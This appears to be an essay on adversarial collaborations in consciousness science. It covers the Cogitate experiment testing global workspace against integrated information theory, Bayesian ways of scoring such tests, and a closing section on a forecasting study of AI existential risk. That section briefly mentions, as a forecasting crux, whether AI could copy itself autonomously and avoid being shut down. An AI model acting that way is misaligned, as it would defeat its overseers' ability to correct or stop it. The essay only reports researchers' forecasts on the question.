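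Over the next nine months the theorists worked out which predictions they would commit to. Melloni and colleagues list five predictions, and the first experiment tested three main ones. The researchers preregistered them, with criteria for passing and failing, and agreed how much each one mattered to each theory.

| Question | GNWT's prediction | IIT's prediction | Critical for |
|---|---|---|---|
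| Where can researchers decode what a person sees? | In the prefrontal cortex, among other areas | Best in posterior cortex, with nothing gained by adding prefrontal data | GNWT |
| How does the brain maintain it? | Brief prefrontal ignition when the image appears and again when it disappears | Posterior activity that lasts as long as the experience | Both |
| Which areas synchronise? | Prefrontal cortex with areas that respond to particular kinds of object, briefly | Those same areas with early visual cortex, throughout the experience | Both |

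The first prediction was not critical for IIT because the theory holds that consciousness depends on how a system affects itself, not on whether an outside observer can read information from it. On the second, IIT had to pass tests of both how long the activity lasted and whether it carried information about the image. For GNWT, the activity mattered most because both sides accepted that a brief return of specific information when an image disappeared would be hard to detect.

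GNWT's second prediction is that the workspace ignites again when a picture vanishes. Dehaene thought the workspace only needs to act when something changes, so it need not stay active while the picture is visible. This is surprising, because someone who looks at a picture for a second and a half seems to see it the whole time. After the first ignition, the brain can store the picture in a silent form, perhaps through short-lived changes in the connections between neurons. When the picture vanishes, the stored version is out of date, and a second ignition should update it. Melloni and colleagues add that the person has to notice the picture vanish for this second ignition to occur.

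### The experiment

Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, showed 256 participants clear images of faces, objects, letters and "false fonts", which are meaningless shapes that look like letters. Each category had 20 examples, seen from the front, the left or the right. An image stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds. In each block of trials, participants pressed a button when they saw either of two targets. When the targets were a particular face and a particular object, other faces and objects were relevant to the task, while letters and false fonts were irrelevant. In other blocks the targets were a letter and a false font, so faces and objects were irrelevant.

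This arrangement dealt with an old complaint about research on consciousness. When participants have to report what they see, the front of the brain may be active because they are preparing the report. Here the researchers could look at the brain's response to a face that the participant plainly saw but had no reason to do anything about. (A separate experiment with a surprise memory test confirmed that people were conscious of the irrelevant images.)

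The consortium used three ways of measuring brain activity, because each has weaknesses that a theorist could blame for a bad result. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), used with 120 people, tracks blood flow and locates activity well, but it is slow. Magnetoencephalography (MEG), used with 102, detects magnetic fields outside the head and is fast but less precise about location. The remaining 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. These intracranial recordings are fast and precise, but only where there is an electrode. At least two laboratories collected each type of data.

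For fMRI and MEG, the researchers tuned their analysis methods on a third of the usable data, added those methods to the preregistration, and then ran them on the other two thirds. This kept them from adjusting a method until it gave the result they liked and reporting that result as a test. They didn't split the intracranial data this way, because patients with implanted electrodes are rare and the pandemic made recruitment harder. Many of the most informative results came from the intracranial data, so they lacked this safeguard.

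Theory-neutral teams collected and analysed the data, and Ferrante and colleagues describe the adversaries as separated from both tasks, but the separation wasn't quite complete. ARC-COGITATE's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, the project's web page about the paper, names Melanie Boly, one of the IIT proponents, as the principal investigator for intracranial recordings at the Wisconsin site. It also lists her and Theofanis Panagiotaropoulos, who helped to write the adversaries' discussions, among the methodological advisers. Other people recorded the patients at Wisconsin, and there is no sign that the overlap in roles affected the results. But a project that wants both camps to accept its neutrality would do better to avoid such overlap.

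The work took seven years. The researchers registered their first plan in 2019, shortly before the pandemic closed laboratories. They showed early results at a conference in Amsterdam in July 2022, and *PLOS ONE* published their methods in February 2023. In June 2023 they announced the findings in New York, posted a preprint and submitted the paper to *Nature*, which published it on 30 April 2025 after several rounds of revision. The full dataset became public the following month.

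### Where the brain carries what a person sees

To decode a perception, researchers train a program to identify from brain activity what someone is looking at. Ferrante and colleagues trained theirs on images that were irrelevant to the task and tested it on relevant ones, and also did the reverse, so that it couldn't succeed by detecting the task.

Guessing would correctly distinguish faces from objects half the time. With data from electrodes in posterior cortex, the program was right more than 95% of the time, for about as long as the image was on the screen. With data from prefrontal electrodes, it was right about 70% of the time, and only for a few tenths of a second. The fMRI results showed a similar pattern, with accuracy of about 75% in posterior cortex and 60% in a few frontal regions. So the prefrontal cortex carries some information about what people see even when they don't need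 it, as GNWT requires.

But people who see a face also see which way it is turned, and GNWT did badly on this test. Decoding the orientation from posterior electrodes was about 95% accurate, compared with 33% for guessing among the three orientations. Decoding from prefrontal electrodes and prefrontal fMRI was no better than chance. The prefrontal electrode data were between five and nine times more probable if prefrontal cortex carried no information about orientation than if it did. Decoding from prefrontal MEG reached 35%, but the signal may have leaked from areas further back.

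As IIT's supporters had predicted, adding prefrontal data to posterior data didn't improve the decoding. This is weak evidence for IIT, because GNWT's supporters expected the same result. In their theory, the workspace broadcasts information that other areas already have.

### How long the activity lasts

The second prediction failed most clearly. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when an image appeared. None showed the pattern GNWT predicted, with responses both when the image appeared and when it disappeared.

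The instruments are unlikely to explain this result, because the same analysis found the pattern in 10 electrodes in visual areas, and the prefrontal electrodes responded strongly to the start of the same images. In a further search with looser assumptions about timing, the researchers found one prefrontal electrode that responded to both the start and the end of an image, but it did so 0.15 seconds after each, earlier than the 0.3 to 0.5 seconds GNWT's supporters had predicted.

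IIT narrowly met the criteria agreed beforehand. Of 657 posterior electrodes, 25 stayed active for as long as the image was shown. Twelve of these, mostly in early visual areas, stayed active for every category of image, and the other 13 only for particular categories, mostly faces. Of the 53 electrodes that responded selectively to faces, most were active only briefly at the start, and 8 showed the sustained activity that IIT's supporters wanted.

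The researchers also measured how long the information in these signals lasted by comparing the activity patterns for different images over time. Patterns in posterior cortex differed between faces and objects, and between one object and another, for as long as the image was shown. Information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second, although the face was still visible and presumably still looked turned. This is a problem for IIT, which identifies the experience with what is going on in posterior cortex at the time. The MEG data supported neither theory on any of these points.

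### Which areas synchronise

According to both IIT and GNWT, seeing a face requires distant groups of neurons to act together, so supporters of both theories predicted that the electrical rhythms of these groups would synchronise. IIT's supporters expected the areas that respond to faces or objects to synchronise with early visual cortex, the first cortical areas to process signals from the eyes, for as long as the experience lasted. GNWT's supporters expected those areas to synchronise briefly with the prefrontal cortex instead.

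Both theories' predictions were wrong on the agreed measure. The electrodes detected some synchrony with early visual cortex, but it lasted less than 0.75 seconds, occurred at lower frequencies than IIT's supporters had predicted, and mostly reflected the brain's immediate response to the image. They detected no synchrony with the prefrontal cortex during the period GNWT's supporters had specified.

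Ferrante and colleagues then tried a second measure, which tracks whether the strength of two signals rises and falls together. With this measure, they did find a link between the prefrontal cortex and the face and object areas at about the right time. They also found a link between early visual cortex and the object areas, though again only briefly. Including the second measure makes the results favor GNWT, but the researchers describe that analysis as exploratory, so it is weaker evidence.

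IIT failed the test for sustained synchrony, but the electrodes could have missed it. Only 12 were in early visual cortex, against 472 in the prefrontal cortex, and the second measure had data from just four patients for the pairing of early visual cortex with face areas. MEG and fMRI covered these areas more evenly and didn't show sustained synchrony either, but fMRI is too slow to follow such rhythms, and MEG also missed the sustained activity that the electrodes found.

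### Three voices, and no converts

The researchers first presented these results in public on 23 June 2023, at a New York University event that also featured rock music and a rap about consciousness. A chart on a screen showed successes in green and failures in red. IIT had slightly more green, and the audience reacted as if IIT had won. That evening Koch also conceded a 25-year-old bet to the philosopher David Chalmers. Koch had wagered that science would by then have found the brain activity that goes with consciousness.

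The consortium's leaders insisted that nobody had won, and the article in *Nature* has no joint verdict. Like Kahneman and Hertwig, the parties wrote separate discussions, with the neutral researchers' in the main text and each camp's in the supplement. The neutral researchers considered the missing synchrony the most direct challenge to IIT and the missing second ignition the most substantial challenge to GNWT. They also questioned whether the prefrontal cortex broadcasts everything a person is conscious of, or only abstract information such as the category of what they see.

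Boly, Koch and Tononi counted two successes out of three. At the New York event, Boly announced that the results supported IIT's claim that posterior cortex is sufficient for consciousness without the prefrontal cortex. But the experiment couldn't show what people would experience without a prefrontal cortex, because every participant had one, and many of the electrodes there responded to the images.

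The IIT camp attributed the missing synchrony mainly to the shortage of electrodes, which is reasonable. Their other explanations are less convincing. They suggested that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies than they had predicted, but the low-frequency synchrony in the data was too brief to support IIT. They also noted that the consortium had relaxed the preregistered rule about which electrodes to include, but Ferrante and colleagues report that the stricter rule gave similar results.

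Dehaene was also pleased. According to *Methodological issues in consciousness research* (Kirkeby-Hinrup, Stephens and colleagues, 2025), the presenters had quoted Kahneman as saying that "no one changes their mind". Dehaene joked on stage that he had decided to follow Kahneman's advice. He was most interested in whether images that had nothing to do with the task would produce ignition in the frontal brain, and they had. He suspected that the second ignition was missing because participants' minds had wandered, so they weren't conscious of the image when it disappeared.

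The published protocol included the condition about noticing the disappearance, so it would be unfair to call Dehaene's explanation an excuse invented afterwards. The experiment also gave participants no reason to care how long an image stayed up. Still, the predicted information was missing even at the end of task-relevant images, when participants should have been paying more attention, and it is hard to miss an image in the middle of the screen giving way to a blank. His explanation would be easy to test by asking participants to judge how long each image lasted. Under the 2001 protocol for adversarial collaboration, which guarantees a second experiment, he could have asked for this test.

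### Did the experiment test the theories at all?

Dehaene also complained that the hurdles for IIT were lower. He told Quanta Magazine that "there was no real test of the complex mathematical core" of IIT. The philosopher Ned Block said in New York that evidence that consciousness is located in the back of the brain isn't evidence for IIT in particular. Several other theories also place it there.

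IIT's third prediction depends on several assumptions that supporters have added to the theory. IIT says that an experience is a structure of causes and effects. Its supporters add that when someone sees a face at a certain place, the neurons for the face and those for the place must be causally bound together. They also assume that neurons bound in this way will synchronise, that they will do so in the gamma range (a band of fast rhythms), and that electrodes in the right places will detect it. If the electrodes detect no synchrony, the theorists can give up any of these assumptions and keep the claim about causes and effects. Boly, Koch and Tononi gave up the assumption that the synchrony must be in the gamma range, and doubted that the electrodes could have detected it.

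Ferrante and colleagues anticipated that theorists could respond to bad results by changing the proposed biology while keeping the mathematical or computational core. They say this applies to GNWT too. A supporter could keep its core claim that consciousness is global broadcasting, but decide that the prefrontal cortex matters less to the broadcast than Dehaene thought. The researchers tested the theories' claims about the brain because current methods can't easily test the core of either theory.

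*Beyond Cortical Signatures* (Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige, 2026) attributes the trouble more to what researchers measure than to theorists' excuses. Many theories make predictions about the same few quantities, so a failed prediction counts against every theory that made it. For example, the absence of detailed visual information from the prefrontal cortex also counts against those higher-order theories in which that area supplies the content of experience. Similarly, the sustained activity in posterior cortex also supports some of IIT's competitors.

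IIT probably did worse than the audience in New York thought. It failed the prediction about synchrony, which was the most distinctive of its three, and the two it passed would have come out much the same if certain rival theories were true. A count of green and red squares doesn't show this. GNWT's failure over the second ignition was also on a fairly distinctive prediction, and the evidence for that failure is better because hundreds of electrodes were in the right place.

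Some critics think the two theories are about different things. The psychologist Olivia Carter told Quanta Magazine that IIT is about the content of experience, while GNWT is more about working memory and attention. Kirkeby-Hinrup and colleagues find such differences in subject throughout the field. They cite a review that identified at least 29 theories, each with its own conception of consciousness, and they doubt that such theories will converge. If Carter is right, IIT and GNWT could both be true, and an experiment that set them against each other would have been misconceived. But the two theories make different predictions about what the brain does when someone sees a face, and the experiment tested those predictions.

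Adrian Owen and Melvyn Goodale, two senior consciousness researchers, gave a harsher assessment in *Neuron* in October 2026. According to *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?* (Highfield, 2026), they observe that Cogitate left both theories largely intact even though the data challenged predictions on both sides. They think grand theories can absorb nearly anything because supporters reclassify negative findings as "implementation problems". They would prefer careful experiments that answer practical questions. Owen's best-known work began with such an experiment, in which he asked a patient in a vegetative state to imagine playing tennis and saw her brain respond as a healthy person's would.

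Owen and Goodale are right that neither theory has been refuted, but it is less clear that the exercise was wasted. Before it, Dehaene had not formally committed to a prediction about brain activity 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after an image disappears. Anyone who now defends GNWT has to address the result, and other researchers can judge how well they do so.

### The accusation of pseudoscience

In September 2023, three months after the event in New York, researchers posted an open letter, signed by more than 100 academics, that called IIT pseudoscience. They objected that IIT implies that many things almost nobody regards as conscious are conscious, perhaps including plants. Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* quotes the central passage, in which the signatories argued that the label should apply until researchers could test the theory as a whole,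 "not just some hand-picked auxiliary components trivially shared ...". They added that they did not think IIT lacked intellectual merit.

The letter was partly about Cogitate. The critics argued that the experiment had not lived up to its claims because it left the fundamentals of IIT untested (The New York Times, 2025). Lau, whose own theories had dropped out of the project at the planning stage, co-wrote the letter.

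Several researchers who had doubts about IIT objected more strongly to the letter. Anil Seth, who has criticised the theory, wrote in Nautilus that nearly half the respondents to a survey at the field's main conference had considered IIT definitely or probably promising. Erik Hoel was surprised to find himself defending IIT in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Ambitious theories of consciousness are not "scientific misinformation"*. He feared a "consciousness winter", in which outsiders who think nobody should study consciousness would use the letter against everyone in the field. He also objected to a panel of experts declaring an idea misinformation when they could argue against it like anyone else.

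The signatories set out their case at more length in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (IIT-Concerned, Klincewicz and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Neuroscience* in March 2025. The signatories include the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Carter. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues replied in the same journal with *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?* They said the first letter had "much fervor and little fact", and that the attack revealed a crisis in the field's dominant approach, which explains consciousness by the computations a system performs. IIT starts from consciousness itself, so they thought it was bound to look illegitimate to people who took the computational approach for granted. A third comment, *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness* (Gomez-Marin and Seth, 2025), assessed the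 charge critically and tried to draw some positive lessons from the clash.

The letter's complaint about auxiliary components is sound, and Dehaene and Block had made much the same point without alleging pseudoscience. But the signatories derived too strict a standard from it, that a theory is unscientific until someone can test all of it. This standard would also cast doubt on GNWT, because nobody has directly tested its computational core either. And not all the components in the experiment were trivial or widely shared. IIT's supporters publicly made a fairly distinctive prediction about synchrony, and it failed. IIT's implications about plants are a fair reason to think it is false, but they don't show that its supporters refuse to test it.

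The dispute also suggests a limit on what an adversarial collaboration can do for a field. The participating theorists had agreed to the collaboration, neutral laboratories had worked on it for years, and the results fully supported neither theory. Yet within three months of the announcement, researchers outside the collaboration were arguing about whether one of the theories should have been included.

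### The video game and the animals

The second experiment should help with a serious weakness of the first, in which participants saw every image clearly. The researchers therefore couldn't compare brain activity for images people saw with activity for images they missed. Posterior cortex might track an image for as long as it is on the screen, whether or not the participant is conscious of it. Ferrante and colleagues answer that they were looking for failed predictions, and that a failure is more telling when the image is easy to see. This is a good defence of the results that went against the theories, but not of the results that supported them, and IIT had more of those.

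Dehaene had preferred the second design from the start. Participants play an absorbing, Tetris-like video game while faces and objects appear in the background. The game occasionally stops, and they say whether they saw the latest image. The Cogitate Consortium's *Overview of COGITATE* explains that players sometimes miss a clearly visible image because the game has their attention. The researchers can then compare seen and unseen images that are physically the same. They can also test a prediction that the first experiment had to leave out, about how brain activity just before an image appears affects whether the person sees it. GNWT's supporters expect people to miss more images when the prefrontal cortex is already busy, while IIT's supporters expect the state of the posterior cortex to determine whether people see an image.

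In 2023 Quanta Magazine expected results in 2024. The consortium has since released separate preregistrations for the fMRI and MEG parts, but as of late 2026 it doesn't appear to have published any findings.

A separate collaboration is testing the same two theories in macaques and mice. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, February 2026) describes the plan but reports no results. The researchers will record individual neurons with fine probes while the animals watch or listen to long, clear stimuli. Denser recording from sensory areas should show whether the synchrony IIT predicts was missing from earlier results only because there were too few electrodes. The researchers will also interfere with the prefrontal cortex, using electrical stimulation in the monkeys and light to silence neurons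 in the mice. This can show what happens to the rest of the brain when the prefrontal cortex stops working normally, which passive recording in people cannot.

This last test may not distinguish between the two theories. GNWT passes if disrupting the prefrontal cortex changes how well researchers can decode the stimulus from the parietal cortex in monkeys, and makes the decoding worse in mice. IIT passes if they can still decode the stimulus from posterior areas at better than chance. If disruption makes the decoding worse but still better than chance, which seems quite likely, both theories pass.

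GNWT's predictions have also changed since the human experiment. Gibbons and colleagues now say that ignition at the end of a stimulus is "not a direct prediction" of the theory, because it depends on the subject noticing the end, and they give it only a weak role in the scoring. To pass the timing test, GNWT now needs information about the stimulus to appear in the prefrontal and parietal cortex when the stimulus starts, and the human experiment had already found some in the prefrontal cortex. The new protocol also drops the silent storage that made Dehaene's original prediction distinctive. Instead, the workspace actively maintains a perception for as long as the animal is conscious of it. Tononi and Koch co-authored both protocols, but Dehaene did not co-author the new one, so the changes may reflect differences among GNWT's supporters as much as a retreat. Either way, the animal experiments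 can no longer repeat the theory's clearest failure in humans.

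## Agreeing beforehand how far a result should change each side's mind

Before the first Cogitate experiment, the theorists agreed on what would count as passing or failing each prediction. *No Support Beyond Reach* (Chis-Ciure, 2026) notes that the plan also had a third verdict, "challenge", for results that counted against a theory but were inconclusive because of the limits of current methods. These criteria could establish that a prediction had failed, but not how much confidence in the theory anyone should then lose, and the two camps went on disagreeing about that.

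Both camps blamed their failed predictions on auxiliary assumptions. This wasn't absurd, because instruments sometimes fail to detect things, and it would be a mistake to drop a good theory after every bad reading. So adversaries need to agree, before they see the data, how much of the blame for a failure could reasonably fall on something other than the theory.

### Core and protective belt

Lakatos thought that scientists were often right to protect a theory. He divided theories into a core of defining claims and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that connect the core to observations. When a prediction fails, scientists usually revise the belt and keep the core. Lakatos called the resulting series of versions a research programme. A programme is progressive if the revisions yield new predictions and some of these come true. Otherwise it is degenerating, but even then no single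 experiment is enough to reject it, and scientists give it up only when they have a better one.

Negro's *(Dis)confirming Theories of Consciousness and Their Predictions* applies this to IIT and GNWT and places their claims in layers, each needing more outside assumptions than the one before.

| | IIT | GNWT |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Consciousness is integrated information, with physical requirements that match the properties of experience | A perception is conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many other processes |
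| First belt | A particular mathematical definition of phi | Neurons with long-range connections do the broadcasting |
| Second belt | The back of the cortex has the gridlike wiring that gives high phi | The prefrontal cortex has the most neurons of this kind |

Even the formula for phi is outside the core, because IIT's supporters have changed it several times while keeping the idea that consciousness is integrated information. Dehaene complained that Cogitate had not tested IIT's mathematics. On Negro's view this is normal, since experiments always test a theory through its protective belt of auxiliary assumptions.

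Negro therefore rejects the popular view that each experiment in an adversarial collaboration eliminates a competing theory. He proposes three things to consider when judging how much a result matters. Two of them are the prediction's distance from the theory's core, because the theory is easy to repair when a distant prediction fails, and its boldness, or how much it departs from what everyone else expects. For example, IIT's supporters boldly predict that neurons which are inactive but able to fire can contribute to consciousness, which no other neuroscientific theory implies.

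The last consideration is whether the theory was built to fit the finding. People can lose the cerebellum, a large structure at the back of the brain, without losing consciousness. IIT's supporters often present this as a fact that any theory must explain, and it helped to motivate theirs, so they get little credit for explaining it. Supporters of recurrent processing theory, which attributes consciousness to feedback loops in sensory areas, get more credit because their theory explains the same fact without having been designed to. Old findings can count too. Astronomers knew about Mercury's odd orbit long before Einstein, and it still supported general relativity because he hadn't built the theory to explain it.

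This explains how theorists behave, and Negro considers Dehaene rational for defending GNWT until more results arrive. But it would explain almost any defence, because Negro doesn't specify how much a failed prediction should lower confidence in a theory. It also isn't always clear how far a prediction lies from the theory's core. Chis-Ciure points out that Negro judged all three of Cogitate's predictions to be quite peripheral, while a later map of IIT by Negro and colleagues ranked the one about synchrony as the theory's most important neural prediction. Chis-Ciure thinks these judgements can both be correct because they measure different things. That may be right, but a theorist whose prediction failed could then choose whichever judgement suited them better.

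### Giving credit and blame by the same rule

Chis-Ciure worries about a "one-way evidential ratchet", in which supporters credit the whole theory when a prediction succeeds but blame the first auxiliary assumption they find when it fails. IIT's supporters came close to this in 2023, when they counted two successes for the theory and attributed its failure mainly to the electrodes.

He proposes that a success should support a part of a theory only if a matching failure would have counted against that part, or against something at least as central to the theory. If supporters would have blamed a failed prediction on the instrument, then after a successful one they can say that the instrument and the analysis worked as expected, but they can't claim support for the theory's core. To make this enforceable, the adversaries would state in the preregistration which part of the theory each possible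 outcome counts against, and what its supporters have agreed to change if that outcome occurs. Supporters could still revise the theory afterwards, but the revised version would keep its earlier support only for the parts they left unchanged, and the failure would stay on the record.

We should expect this symmetry because the probabilities a theory assigns to all possible outcomes add up to one. If a theory makes one outcome more probable than its rival does, it must make the remaining outcomes, taken together, less probable, so no honest test can favor the theory under every possible outcome.

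The rule would have exposed a gap in Cogitate's plan, which didn't specify what a success could count as evidence for. But it limits only which part of a theory a success can support, not how strongly. Two theorists could agree that a failure counts against GNWT's claim about the prefrontal cortex, and one could lose nearly all confidence in that claim while the other lost almost none.

### Updating the odds

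Corcoran, Hohwy and Friston (2023), in *Accelerating Scientific Progress Through Bayesian Adversarial Collaboration*, propose to measure the amount. They treat an adversarial collaboration as a way to accumulate evidence, so a study can be worth running even if it won't settle the dispute. Their method is Bayesian, which means that it uses probabilities to represent how strongly people believe something and a fixed rule to revise them. In its simplest form it has four steps:

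1. Each side states how probable it thinks each theory is before the experiment.
2. The adversaries list the possible outcomes and record how probable each one would be if theory A were true, and how probable if theory B were true.
3. They run the experiment, take the two probabilities recorded for the outcome that occurred, and divide one by the other. This gives the likelihood ratio.
4. Each side multiplies its earlier odds by the likelihood ratio to get its new odds.

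The last step is the rule for revising beliefs:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior odds are the odds before the result, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. Someone who is 90% confident in A and gives B the other 10% has prior odds of 9 to 1 in favor of A. Statisticians often call the ratio of the result's probability under A to its probability under B a Bayes factor, which *The JASP guidelines for conducting and reporting a Bayesian analysis* defines as the degree to which the data should change beliefs about the two hypotheses. A Bayes factor of 1 means the result is equally probable under both theories and shouldn't change anyone's mind.

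Suppose theory A makes a certain brain signal likely when people see a face, and theory B makes it unlikely. The adversaries agree that a null result, in which the signal doesn't appear, has a probability of 0.2 if A is true and 0.7 if B is true. They run the experiment and find no signal. The likelihood ratio is 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.29. Someone who began with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of A now has odds of about 2.6 to 1, a probability of 72%.

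| Result | Believer, who began at 90% for A | Sceptic, who began at 10% for A |
|---|---|---|
| One null | 72% | 3% |
| Two independent nulls | 42% | 0.9% |
| Three independent nulls | 17% | 0.3% |
| One experiment that finds the signal | 96% | 23% |

After one null result, the believer can reasonably still think A is probably true, but by the third, a believer who followed the agreed rule would think A is probably false. A believer who stays at 90% after the first null result has broken the agreement, and anyone can see this from the recorded numbers.

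The rule can also handle the excuse that the instrument was at fault, provided somebody raises it beforehand. Suppose everyone allows a 50% chance that the method would miss the signal even if it were there. A null is then fairly likely under either theory, with a probability of 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.6 if A is true and 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.7) = 0.85 if B is true. The likelihood ratio rises to about 0.71, so after one null the believer's confidence in A falls only to 86%. The believer should also now be 80% sure that the method couldn't have detected the signal.

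Repeating the experiment may not help. If each new study has a separate 50% chance of missing the signal, three nulls lower the believer's confidence to 76%. But if all three use the same method and it either works every time or never does, the believer's confidence ends up at 87%, slightly higher than after a single null, because three nulls in a row are mostly a sign that the method is broken. The adversaries would do better to spend their money on showing that the method can detect such a signal in at least one setting. Cogitate found neither the second ignition that GNWT predicted nor the synchrony that IIT predicted, but it had much better evidence that its methods could have detected the ignition.

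Some scientists dislike the idea of recording beliefs. One adversary surveyed by Isch and colleagues objected that "Scientists' priors are not relevant for science!" The scheme can largely accommodate this view, because the adversaries can publish the likelihood ratio alone and readers can apply it to their own prior odds.

Finding a basis for numbers like 0.2 and 0.7 is harder. Few theories of consciousness yield a probability for anything, and Chis-Ciure observes that the mathematics can't be applied to a theory that exists only in words. The adversaries then have to estimate or negotiate the numbers, which gives a nervous believer a reason to hedge. Hedging limits how far a null would lower the believer's confidence, but it also limits how far a signal would raise the sceptic's. If the believer in the example had insisted that a null had a probability of 0.5 under A, a null would have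 taken them only to 87%, but finding the signal would have moved the sceptic from 10% to 16% instead of 23%.

### Three theories in the INTREPID consortium

The INTREPID consortium, another of the consciousness collaborations funded by Templeton, has planned to use this approach. It grew out of two online workshops in late 2020 and is testing IIT against two theories in which the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input. Cyriel Pennartz's neurorepresentationalism holds that conscious experience arises when the brain combines its inferences across senses and features, such as colour and shape. The other theory, which comes from Karl Friston's work on active inference, holds that what a person is conscious of can change only if the brain selects an action to reduce uncertainty. Shifting attention counts as an action. *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness*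 (Corcoran, Haun and colleagues, 2025), a joint review by the adversaries, compares all three theories.

One of the experiments uses the blind spot, the patch of each eye's view that goes undetected because the retina has no light receptors where the optic nerve leaves the eye. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (Abbatecola, 't Hart and colleagues, 2026) describes how laboratories in Glasgow and Toronto will show people pairs of dots, either on opposite sides of the blind spot or elsewhere, and ask which pair is closer together. Other tasks test the apparent size of circles and the apparent curve of a moving dot's path. Because less visual cortex corresponds to the blind spot, IIT can be taken to predict that space there will seem smaller. On the other two theories, the brain's internal model should make up for all or most of the difference.

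Another of the consortium's three main experiments, in Melbourne and Jena, tests Friston's theory most directly. In *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) explain that a rotating pattern can make a face at the edge of a person's view seem to vanish while it is still on the screen. In one condition, people then look towards where the face was. In the other, they keep their eyes still while the display moves to replay an earlier eye movement, so that the eye receives the same image. If action affects awareness as Friston's theory requires, the face should reappear sooner when people move their eyes.

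The lead theorists recorded predictions for all three main experiments and how confident they were in each. Their main predictions for these two were:

| | Distances across the blind spot | Time until the face reappears when people move their eyes |
|---|---|---|
| IIT | Seem shorter (medium confidence) | Shorter or unchanged (low) |
| Neurorepresentationalism | Seem slightly shorter or unchanged (high) | Shorter or unchanged (medium) |
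| Active inference | Unchanged (medium) | Shorter (high) |

Robinson and colleagues use confidence to weight how much a result matters to a theory. Confidence is low where the theory's supporters had to add many auxiliary assumptions to predict anything. This applies Negro's point about distance from the core, and the supporters have to declare that distance before they know whether they will need it to excuse a failed prediction.

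Abbatecola and colleagues plan to turn each theory's predictions into a statistical model and compare how probable the actual data are under each model. This probability is called the model evidence. Because every theory makes some prediction about every experiment, the consortium can combine the evidence across experiments.

Several of the predictions overlap, and under pass and fail criteria neurorepresentationalism could pass the blind-spot test whether distances seemed slightly shorter or the same. A Bayesian analysis penalises vague predictions. Suppose that one theory's supporters split their probability evenly between "shorter" and "unchanged", while a rival's supporters put 90% on "unchanged" and 10% on "shorter". If distances look unchanged, the result fits both predictions, but the odds move towards the rival by a factor of 1.8. If distances look shorter, the odds move towards the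 first theory by a factor of 5.

The scheme depends on the theorists' predictions, though, and these are rather loose. Abbatecola and colleagues acknowledge that the theorists predicted the direction of the effects but not their size. IIT's supporters didn't define how much shrinkage would matter. For neurorepresentationalism, a "small" effect is one that just reaches statistical significance, but whether an effect is significant depends on how many people take part as well as on how much space shrinks. The theorists also gave their confidence as low, medium or high, so somebody has to turn these words into numbers, and different choices could favour different theories. Simulated data published with the protocol show roughly what each theory's supporters expect, which should limit the room for argument.

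The consortium could also commit more firmly to the analysis. Abbatecola and colleagues say they will use it, while Robinson and colleagues say only that it "may be performed". If the adversaries can decide whether to calculate the odds after seeing the results, they lose much of the benefit of planning the analysis in advance.

Abbatecola and colleagues had expected results by the end of 2025, but they reported in their January 2026 protocol that data collection was still under way. Robinson and colleagues ask readers not to judge the theories until the consortium has combined all the experiments. They also warn that a theory that wasn't tested might make the same predictions as the winning one. A likelihood ratio compares only the theories included in it, so a theory can beat two poor rivals by a wide margin and still be false.

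### When the evidence is decades away

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tried something similar on a question that no laboratory experiment can test. In April and May 2023 it brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*). Eleven were sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The other eleven were experts concerned about the risk, referred by the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

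The participants spent eight weeks reading background material, arguing online and on video calls, and making forecasts. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. They also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would shift their forecasts for 2100 as much as possible.

The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The median concerned participant's forecast fell from 25% to 20%, but much of that fall had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger, Tetlock and colleagues, *Risk Analysis*, 2025) covers two studies and concludes that neither group changed its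 long-term estimates.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself autonomously and avoid being shut down. Sceptics would worry more if such a group found this, and concerned participants would worry less if it didn't. But the researchers calculated that the answer would, on average, reduce the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%. Progress in many other AI abilities and the near-term economic effects of AI were not strong cruxes, though people often argue about them.

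The median sceptic began at odds of about 1 to 1,000 and the median concerned participant at 1 to 3. Moving the sceptic to the concerned participant's starting odds would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of more than 300, or about five independent results as informative as the null in the worked example. Measuring the gap in percentage points also makes most of the change among sceptics hard to see. A sceptic who went from 0.1% to 1% would have raised their estimate tenfold but narrowed the gap by less than one point.

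The researchers found moderate evidence against carelessness or misunderstanding as the cause of the deadlock, since both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well. The groups also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median forecast that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 was 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned.

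They disagreed far more about what would happen next and how fast. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics put the chance of a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, not far below the concerned group's 40%.

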